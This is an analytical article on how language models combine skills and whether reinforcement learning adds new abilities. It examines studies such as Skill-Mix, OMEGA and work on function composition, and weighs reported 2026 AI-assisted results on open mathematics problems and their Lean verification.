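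Commercial developers also train on many domains at once, and a single-domain experiment can't test Amodei's prediction that such breadth produces generalisation. GURU offers a small test. Training on its six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. On LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks that Cheng and colleagues kept out of the training, the 32-billion-parameter GURU model scored 34.3%, compared with about 28.5% for the two mathematics models. At 7 billion parameters, GURU scored 18.6%, while the best competitor, a model trained mainly on science and mathematics, scored 19.8%. LiveBench includes mathematics and coding, so even the larger model's lead may come partly from subjects it was trained on.

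## Testing whether simpler skills combine into new ones

If a specialised skill is a combination of simpler ones, a model might acquire it without being trained for it and without any single general ability behind it. Suppose a task needs five abilities: recalling a theorem, translating a problem into algebra, calculating, covering every case and keeping track of what remains to be shown. If the model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵.

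| Success at each of the five abilities | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The abilities improve by 20 points and then by 15, while success at the whole task rises by 25 points and then by 44. One weak ability can keep the success rate low. With four abilities at 95% and one at 20%, the model completes the task 16% of the time. Raising the weak ability to 95% increases the success rate to 77%, so a large jump could come from improving a single ability.

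Real abilities are rarely independent. If the problems that are hard to calculate are also hard to translate into algebra, a model tends to fail both steps on the same problems, and its success rate on the whole task is higher than the product of its success rates on each step. Five abilities at 60% each could then give a success rate of anything up to 60%.

This kind of accumulation could happen in the deep world, where a general ability raises all five components, or in the contingent world, where developers train each component separately and the combination follows without further training. A skill that appears without direct training is therefore weaker evidence for a general ability than it seems.

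### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that such jumps mostly come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of an *L*-digit answer right with probability *p*, the chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly *p^L*, as in the horizon formula, but the expected number of wrong digits is *L* × (1 − *p*).

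As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect five-digit answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many changes each would need to become correct, performance improved smoothly with size. Asking more questions also showed that the small models had some ability, which a short test can miss. For example, a model that is right 0.3% of the time has a 74% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

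More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. According to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finer scoring smooths some jumps but not all. In some cases, the results of training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups, which wouldn't happen if every model changed smoothly.

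A partly correct answer is of little use when a single mistake spoils the result, as in a proof, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the component abilities improved gradually. Scores that give partial credit are still valuable because they can show progress before a model can complete a whole task. But getting five digits right is mostly one skill used five times, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether different skills combine.

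### Two theories of how skills accumulate

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a model's error in predicting text. Part of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. Published measurements suggest that the rest, the excess error, falls by about half when the number of parameters and the amount of training text each increase tenfold.

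The theory assumes that understanding any passage requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very long list. It also assumes that a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the passages closely follow the model's excess error. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill.

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a model is competent at most skills, because its mistakes might all fall on passages that need particular skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to limit how concentrated the mistakes can be. If each passage needs a random mix of skills, mistakes on a small share of passages can't cause high error rates on a large share of skills. This gives guarantees of the form "at least 80% of skills have mistakes in at most 16% of their passages".

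Joining passages in pairs extends the guarantee to combinations of skills. A pair contains a mistake about twice as often as a single passage does, but it also involves twice as many skills, which can be regrouped into pairs of skills. If scaling up halves the excess error, the share of joined passages with a mistake returns to the earlier share for single passages, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs. A tenfold increase in scale therefore brings pairs of skills up to the level that single skills had before, and another tenfold increase does the same for sets of four.

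With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four. No training text could include them all, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that were not in its training text.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that text mixes skills at random. Real text doesn't, since few passages need both contract law and topology. The guarantee also covers only most combinations of skills in text like the training text, so an unusual combination needed for a new theorem could easily be an exception. And the theory can't predict how fast errors fall within one field, such as mathematics, when the average over all text improves.

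In Arora and Goyal's account, a general quantity improves and the skills follow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reverse the explanation, so that many separate skills produce the smooth general improvement. They make three assumptions:

- Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and a model has either learned a unit or not.
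- Models learn the units in order of how much each one helps to predict text.
- The frequency with which text calls on the units follows a power law, so that the *k*th unit is needed in proportion to *k*^−(α + 1), where α is a positive constant.

A model that has learned the first *n* units still makes avoidable errors wherever text needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later units gives

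*excess error ∝ n^−α*

With α at 0.4, doubling the number of units cuts the excess error by about a quarter. The overall curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that meets these conditions. It had 500 puzzles, and solving each one meant determining whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others. Small networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, starting with the common ones, while their average error fell smoothly.

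The evidence from language models is much weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the error on most word fragments fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could mean that predicting most fragments takes several units, but we would also expect it if learning were gradual. The researchers then grouped 10,000 fragments by which parts of the smallest network seemed to be involved in predicting them. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank with an exponent of about −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2.

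Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that the units are indivisible. They also treat the units as independent, although some skills probably build on others. A follow-up, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), found that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training.

If the theory is right, test scores can show a strong general factor even if models have no general ability. Models that learn the same units in the same order differ only in *n*, the number of units they have learned. That number would determine every score, so a factor analysis would find a single dominant factor. Developers could still get models to learn mathematical skills earlier by adding mathematical text to the training data.

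The theories differ most over combinations that are missing from the training data. Under Arora and Goyal's assumptions, a model becomes competent at most combinations soon after it becomes competent at the individual skills. Michaud and colleagues' theory allows that combining two skills is itself a unit that a model has to learn, in which case the model could learn a rare combination much later than the skills themselves.

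### Training on parts and testing on wholes

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) draws a few skills at random from a list and asks a model to write a text that uses all of them. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million sets of five, so a model's training data is unlikely to include a text that uses the same set. The test can measure how well a commercial chatbot combines skills, but not how it learned to combine them.

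In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the training as well. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters and one that puts marks around every letter. They gave the functions uninformative names, such as "func_16". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, first learned each function separately by training on correct worked solutions.

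The researchers then trained copies of this model further, without showing the definitions again. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on single functions and another on pairs, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. They trained a third copy on correct solutions to the same pairs, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The test problems combined functions that this further training had left out.

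| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The copy that practised single functions applied them correctly about 90% of the time. If combining them took no extra skill, it should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function ones. It solved far fewer, so applying each function reliably was not enough to solve problems that combined them.

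Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function. After the training, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly found that models given examples in a prompt had to recognise that a task was a combination and match each skill to the right step.

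Practice on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Still, accuracy fell faster with chain length than the product rule predicts. The observed 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per step, which would give 41% on chains of four. Some functions lengthen the string, which may make later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues next tested whether the skill of combining carries over to Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. None of their models practised Countdown by reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the game's basic operations solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Practising single string functions raised this to about 20%, and practising combinations of them as well raised it to 35%. The same practice didn't help a model that hadn't learned Countdown's basic operations.

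This is some of the best evidence that combining skills is itself a general skill, though one that depends on specialised knowledge. It might help explain why training transfers best between domains that are common in pretraining. But the experiment used one fairly small model and two artificial tasks, and even the best version solved only about 6% of problems with four numbers.

Later experiments broadly support the idea that models need some practice at combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but practice on single skills alone might not be enough for combined tasks.

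*Select and Improve* (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion about what reinforcement learning can do alone. Its models worked on chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if the models' initial training had included chains of two, but none if it had included only single problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

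The models' starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems when it began training on them, so it sometimes earned a reward. A model that has never combined anything and starts with chains of three or more may never succeed, and so never earn a reward to learn from.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the approach on less artificial material. It joined existing training problems so that solving each one requires the answer to the one before. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems.

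| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained with chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, which had to combine unfamiliar functions, these models could already solve many chains without special practice. Models evidently learn a good deal during ordinary training about using one result to find another.

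How well a model combines skills also depends on how the parts are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on Countdown carried over to larger problems and to arrangements of the calculation that the model hadn't practised. Models mastered balanced calculations, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). Multiplying the success rates of the component skills wouldn't predict these differences, because the product doesn't depend on the arrangement.

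### Harder problems, combined methods and new methods

Feeding one answer into the next problem is a simple way to combine skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied more demanding kinds of generalisation in mathematics, using 40 programs that generate problems with known answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalisation separately.

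| What the test requires | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| A known method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a twelve-sided figure |
| A combination of known methods | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| A new method | Solve polynomial equations by testing possible fractions | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 |

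The equation in the last row has no fractional solution. It can be solved by substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t*, which turns it into a quadratic equation in *t*⁵.

Training helped with problems moderately harder than those practised. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the practised difficulty and 53 points one level above it. The corresponding gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points. But on greatest common divisors, training on the four easiest levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

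Training greatly improved the model on each method separately, but in almost all settings the gains did not carry over reliably to problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, finding the rank of a matrix, the model did unusually well before training and worse afterward, perhaps because training reinforced the familiar method.

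Yuan and colleagues point out that OMEGA's training contained no combined problems, so training didn't reward the model for learning to combine methods. Their own model also failed when trained without combined problems. The objection is fair but may not explain the whole result, because OMEGA uses problems that a model can't solve by applying one method and then the other. An informative follow-up would train a model on some of OMEGA's combinations and test it on the rest.

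Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models from early 2025, all since replaced. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as problems became more complex. In DeepSeek-R1's failures on matrix problems, the share of reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40% as the matrices grew, and the model guessed more. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate. These figures are approximate because another model, o4-mini, did the labelling. They suggest that mistakes accumulating over more steps do not explain the failures, and that a lower error rate per step would not have been enough without the model also doing more of the calculation.

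### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues for the second view. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models' advantage shrank as *k* grew, and the range of problems they could solve at all often narrowed.

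Training can make a model more reliable and more limited at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves four fifths of the problems in 60% of attempts and never solves the rest.

| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 96% |
| After training | 48% | 80% |

For most users, the trained model is far better. But with enough attempts, the base model solves problems that the trained one has lost.

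Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, however, could add patterns of reasoning that the base model lacked.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the finding may come from the choice of problems. If a base model can already solve a problem within many attempts, it can succeed in training without learning anything new. In their experiment, the model that had practised combinations had an advantage that shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On problems with five functions, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

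*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) supports this reply using a small artificial language of rules for rewriting symbols. The researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. During this training, it first became more reliable at applying single rules, and then found procedures that combined them.

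But a growing advantage at high *k* doesn't prove an ability is new. Suppose a task needs 20 independent abilities, and training raises the success rate of each from 60% to 95%. The chance of completing the task in one attempt rises from 0.004% to 36%. Even with 1,000 attempts, the untrained model would succeed only about 4% of the time. The task would look out of its reach, although it already had every ability the task requires.

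Yuan and colleagues' experiment rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Practice on single functions made the model reliable at those functions, but it barely improved on the harder combinations, no matter how many attempts it had. The improvement in question must have come from learning to combine functions. It is less clear whether that skill was new, since the starting model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts. Reinforcement learning may have turned occasional success at combining two functions into reliable success, which then made longer combinations possible.

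The distinction also depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any proof short enough for it to write. In practice, a solution that appears once in a billion attempts is too rare to find, but making the component abilities more reliable can make it appear often enough. This matters most for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to imitate.

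## Testing the claim on new mathematics

Proving new theorems is the most important specialised skill for testing the claim that gains come from a few general abilities. Open problems also avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems helped solve some problems that leading mathematicians had not expected to see solved for decades. How strongly this supports the claim depends on which parts of mathematical work had limited the models.

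### What solving an open problem takes

To solve an open problem, a model has to do at least five things: know the relevant literature, find an approach that can work, carry out a long argument, check it, and drop failing attempts.

Carrying out the argument depends directly on the step error rate, and checking it is the part of error recovery that detects mistakes. Dropping a failed attempt is error recovery on a larger scale, where the mistake is the choice of approach and the repair is to start again. This needs a different kind of judgement, because every line of a hopeless attempt may be correct. A model could catch all its false steps and still use its whole budget on an approach that cannot work.

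The other two parts have little to do with error rate or recovery. A model that never made a mistake would still fail if it didn't know the theorem it needed, or never thought of using it. In OMEGA, for example, accuracy on most problems that needed a new method stayed near zero after training.

All five parts mattered in early attempts on the Erdős problems. These are more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They first appeared to solve Problem 333, but Erdős had already resolved it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 they solved Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

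Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated the process. This probably helps because, as Tsui found, models correct a mistake much more often when it appears to be somebody else's.

Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar trick in July 2026 by telling its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not to give up. The model then proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known statement about networks. Such instructions add no mathematical knowledge, so if they made the difference, some earlier failures came from giving up too soon.

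### How fewer errors could produce a new theorem

In an invented example, a proof has 200 steps, and a model finds the right approach in 2% of its attempts. With a fatal error rate of 1% per step, it completes the 200 steps 13% of the time once it has the right approach. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises this to 82%. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

*success per attempt = chance of the right approach × (1 − fatal error rate)^200*

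By the pass@k formula, the model then has a 24% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 independent attempts at the higher error rate, and an 81% chance at the lower one. But other improvements would have almost the same effect.

| Change | Success in one attempt | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 attempts) | 0.27% | 24% |
| Fatal error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1.6% | 81% |
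| Model finds the right approach in 12% of attempts | 1.6% | 80% |
| Developer pays for 600 attempts | 0.27% | 80% |

If we know only that a model has started to solve new mathematics problems, we can't tell whether it became more reliable, produced better ideas or used more computing power. Comparing models on the same number of attempts would rule out extra computing power, but not the other two explanations.

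The example assumes that the model has the same 2% chance of finding the right approach to every problem. Suppose instead that it finds the right approach in 20% of attempts on 10% of the problems, and never on the rest. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts would solve 9.3% of the problems at the higher error rate and 10% at the lower one, so making a tenth as many errors would hardly matter. Fewer errors lead to many new theorems only if the model already has some chance of finding the right approach to many problems.

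The calculation also assumes a checker that accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one. At the lower error rate, 100 attempts contain between one and two correct proofs on average, but without a checker nobody knows which ones they are. Picking an attempt at random gives a correct proof 1.6% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help, because two proofs are rarely the same.

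A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs would pass about five bad proofs along with the one or two good ones, so about three quarters of the accepted proofs would be wrong. At the higher error rate, 95% would be wrong.

### The record to December 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose writers already know the answers. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI changed the problems in between. Most models once scored too low on Tier 4 for it to distinguish them, and the best models now score too high.

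Google DeepMind provided some of the few results on open problems where the number of problems attempted is known. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by the company tested Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and announced in January 2026 that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

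The larger claims began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

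On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, through *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. If each group counts as one success, the success rate was about 9%. This estimate is rough because a group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

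On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it determines how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's.

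| Result in 2026 | Produced by | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (May) | OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and simplified it |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Many OpenAI agents | Researchers dispute that the written proof matches the computer-checked one |
| 372 groups of results (October) | OpenAI model | Incomplete |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (October) | OpenAI model | Five physicists, in a committee that OpenAI convened |
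| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November) | Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI | None reported when the authors announced it |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge with Claude | Two groups of specialists, using several checking programs |

News reports disagree about the October results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed them, while International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* said that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors.

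### What a computer check establishes

Most of these checks use Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to test every step. A small program called the kernel does the testing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

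Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to make sure that this statement is the real problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posed about any such proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
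- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Riemann proof passed all four. Two tools confirmed that its theorem matched a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version.

In early November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run these tests on many of OpenAI's October results. The new Navier–Stokes proof was even less settled. It depended on a then-unreleased numerical certificate, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

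A passed check is good evidence that the theorem is true, but weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes. The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines. If each line were a step and nothing caught the mistakes, a model would need a fatal error rate of about one in 25 million to have an even chance of finishing. The best model in Sinha and colleagues' test of adding long lists had an error rate of about one in 10,000. Claude almost certainly wrote many faulty lines, which Lean rejected and Claude replaced.

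Lean therefore detects errors for the model almost perfectly, and it often helps locate them by reporting which line failed. The model still has to correct them, so a long Lean proof does show that the model kept correcting its errors and mostly succeeded. But a model that relies on Lean to find its mistakes may be no better at finding mistakes in a legal argument.

A proof that passes in Lean may not show that the model's written argument is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof and found that they did not correspond. An AI translating a written proof into code can repair or replace a faulty argument, so the theorem may be true even though the written reasoning is wrong.

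### New ideas or reliable use of known ones

If fewer errors were the main cause of these successes, most of the solutions should use known methods in long arguments that people had found too laborious. Solutions that depend on a surprising idea would need another explanation. Mathematicians who have studied the proofs describe solutions of both kinds.

The Yang–Mills result is the clearest case of laborious work. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem has two parts: proving that the theory is mathematically consistent without approximations, and proving that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model dealt with the first part in a proof of about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof built on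 techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except its great complexity. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

We would expect this if models had mainly lacked long and reliable execution. Witten also thinks the mass gap is probably far from solved, because no comparable earlier work exists to build on. If models solve it soon anyway, better execution alone would not explain it well.

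The Navier–Stokes work also followed an approach that people had already developed. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the earlier work on which Alpöge and Buckmaster built their September results for related fluid equations. After the November announcement, Tao (2026) described the new proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as following one of the expected routes. The proof first uses numerical calculation to build an approximate solution that breaks down, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

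In the unit distance result, by contrast, the decisive step was finding the approach. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, but OpenAI's model refuted it with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction intimidating.

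That step may come more from breadth of knowledge than from originality. Few people know both fields well, but a language model is trained on text about both. The extended ECI groups FrontierMath with science questions, which is consistent with this explanation. Breadth of knowledge is also a general property, but the claim about errors and recovery concerns a different one.

The cycle double cover proof is also hard to explain by a lower error rate. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, was surprised that the proof was short. A short proof has few steps where a model can go wrong, so a lower error rate could have helped little in writing it down. It may have helped indirectly, if the model explored many longer arguments before it found the short one.

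The evidence on the Riemann hypothesis is still incomplete. In March 2026, according to Understanding AI, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His first impression was that the actual proof drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

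Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, contrasts the proof with a weaker result about the same function, which OpenAI released in October. He thinks the October proof combines many familiar ideas that other people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression is that the November proof uses "completely different ingredients".

thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge divides the credit for the ideas. He says he had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. By his account, Claude then went far beyond him. In one step, Claude proposed how many copies of a transformation the proof should chain together, and Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

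If the account is accurate, Claude helped develop the approach as well as carrying it out. Alpöge is well placed to judge, although he works for the company that makes Claude and says he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. By his account, an expert had already found a promising direction, so the proof doesn't test what Claude can do alone. In the worked example, that direction would raise the chance of the right approach well above 2%.

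### Computing power, literature search and choice of problems

More computing power explains some of the results better than others. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their Navier–Stokes solution, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express) says the effort involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. An older model might have reached the same solution with a larger budget.

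The October results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that a single agent produced nearly all the results from a single prompt. If so, the model itself must have improved a great deal, because people could already buy a few hours of computing for earlier models. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

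Some early successes came from literature search. In DeepMind's January work, nine of the thirteen answers were old solutions that the list's maintainers had missed. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it tests recall and search rather than reasoning. A model might also reproduce an obscure argument from its training data without citing it, and only a specialist who remembered the source would notice. An overlooked source is much less plausible for the unit distance problem or the Riemann hypothesis, because a solution to either would have been famous.

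The choice of problems matters more. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty, so some are likely to be within a model's reach. DeepMind's team restricted its May test to problems that someone had already written in formal logic. A success rate on such a list can't be applied to mathematics in general.

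Models are particularly well suited to finding counterexamples. Finding one may take an enormous search, but mathematicians can often check it by direct calculation. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when a system of polynomials can be reversed.

Some suspect that companies picked famous problems only after discovering that they were easy for AI. The blogger thezvi argues that the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection, because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out every form of selection. Alpöge chose a problem for which he already had an idea, and a company that fails on a famous problem has no reason to announce it. The October release is more useful for judging selection, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems the model attempted.

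### Training for mathematics

Specialised training is the most serious rival explanation. If a model proves theorems after heavy training on proofs, the contingent account explains its success without assuming any improvement in general ability.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has described the opposite strategy. When a Stanford mathematician proposed working together on hard problems, Brown replied that the most promising route was to advance general reasoning. The professor then sent him the same unsolved problem each time a reasoning model was released, and every answer was wrong. After OpenAI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the newest model still couldn't solve the problem but answered that it couldn't, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. The model also gave "no answer" for the hardest Olympiad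 problem instead of inventing a proof.

Recognising that an attempt has failed is one of the five parts of research and would be useful in almost any field, so the anecdote fits the idea that a general improvement came before the mathematical breakthroughs. But it concerns one problem, and Brown's employer benefits if people believe its models reason well in general.

General reasoning and mathematical training are also hard to separate. Amodei described reinforcement learning as starting with mathematics competitions, and Howlett reports that OpenAI and other companies are investing heavily in pure mathematics as a way to measure progress towards reasoning. The companies have hired accomplished mathematicians. On the day he received the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI. Mathematicians on the staff can choose problems, judge proofs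 and guide training, so a model's success may depend on their expertise even when the prompt contains none.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "in less than a month of training". That would be strong evidence for the deep account if the training was broad and included little mathematics, and for the contingent account if it consisted mainly of mathematics problems. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups and estimates of the computing used with its October results, but neither would show how much mathematics the training included.

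The type of model used is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude are general-purpose models that people also use for programming and office work. Until May 2026, most of the new Erdős solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. This suggests that progress in mathematics didn't need a separate system like AlphaGo, but these models may still have been trained heavily on mathematics.

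### Discovery outside mathematics

If a general ability improved, discoveries should also have become more frequent in other fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares several kinds of public records, mostly up to August 2026, and finds an uneven pattern.

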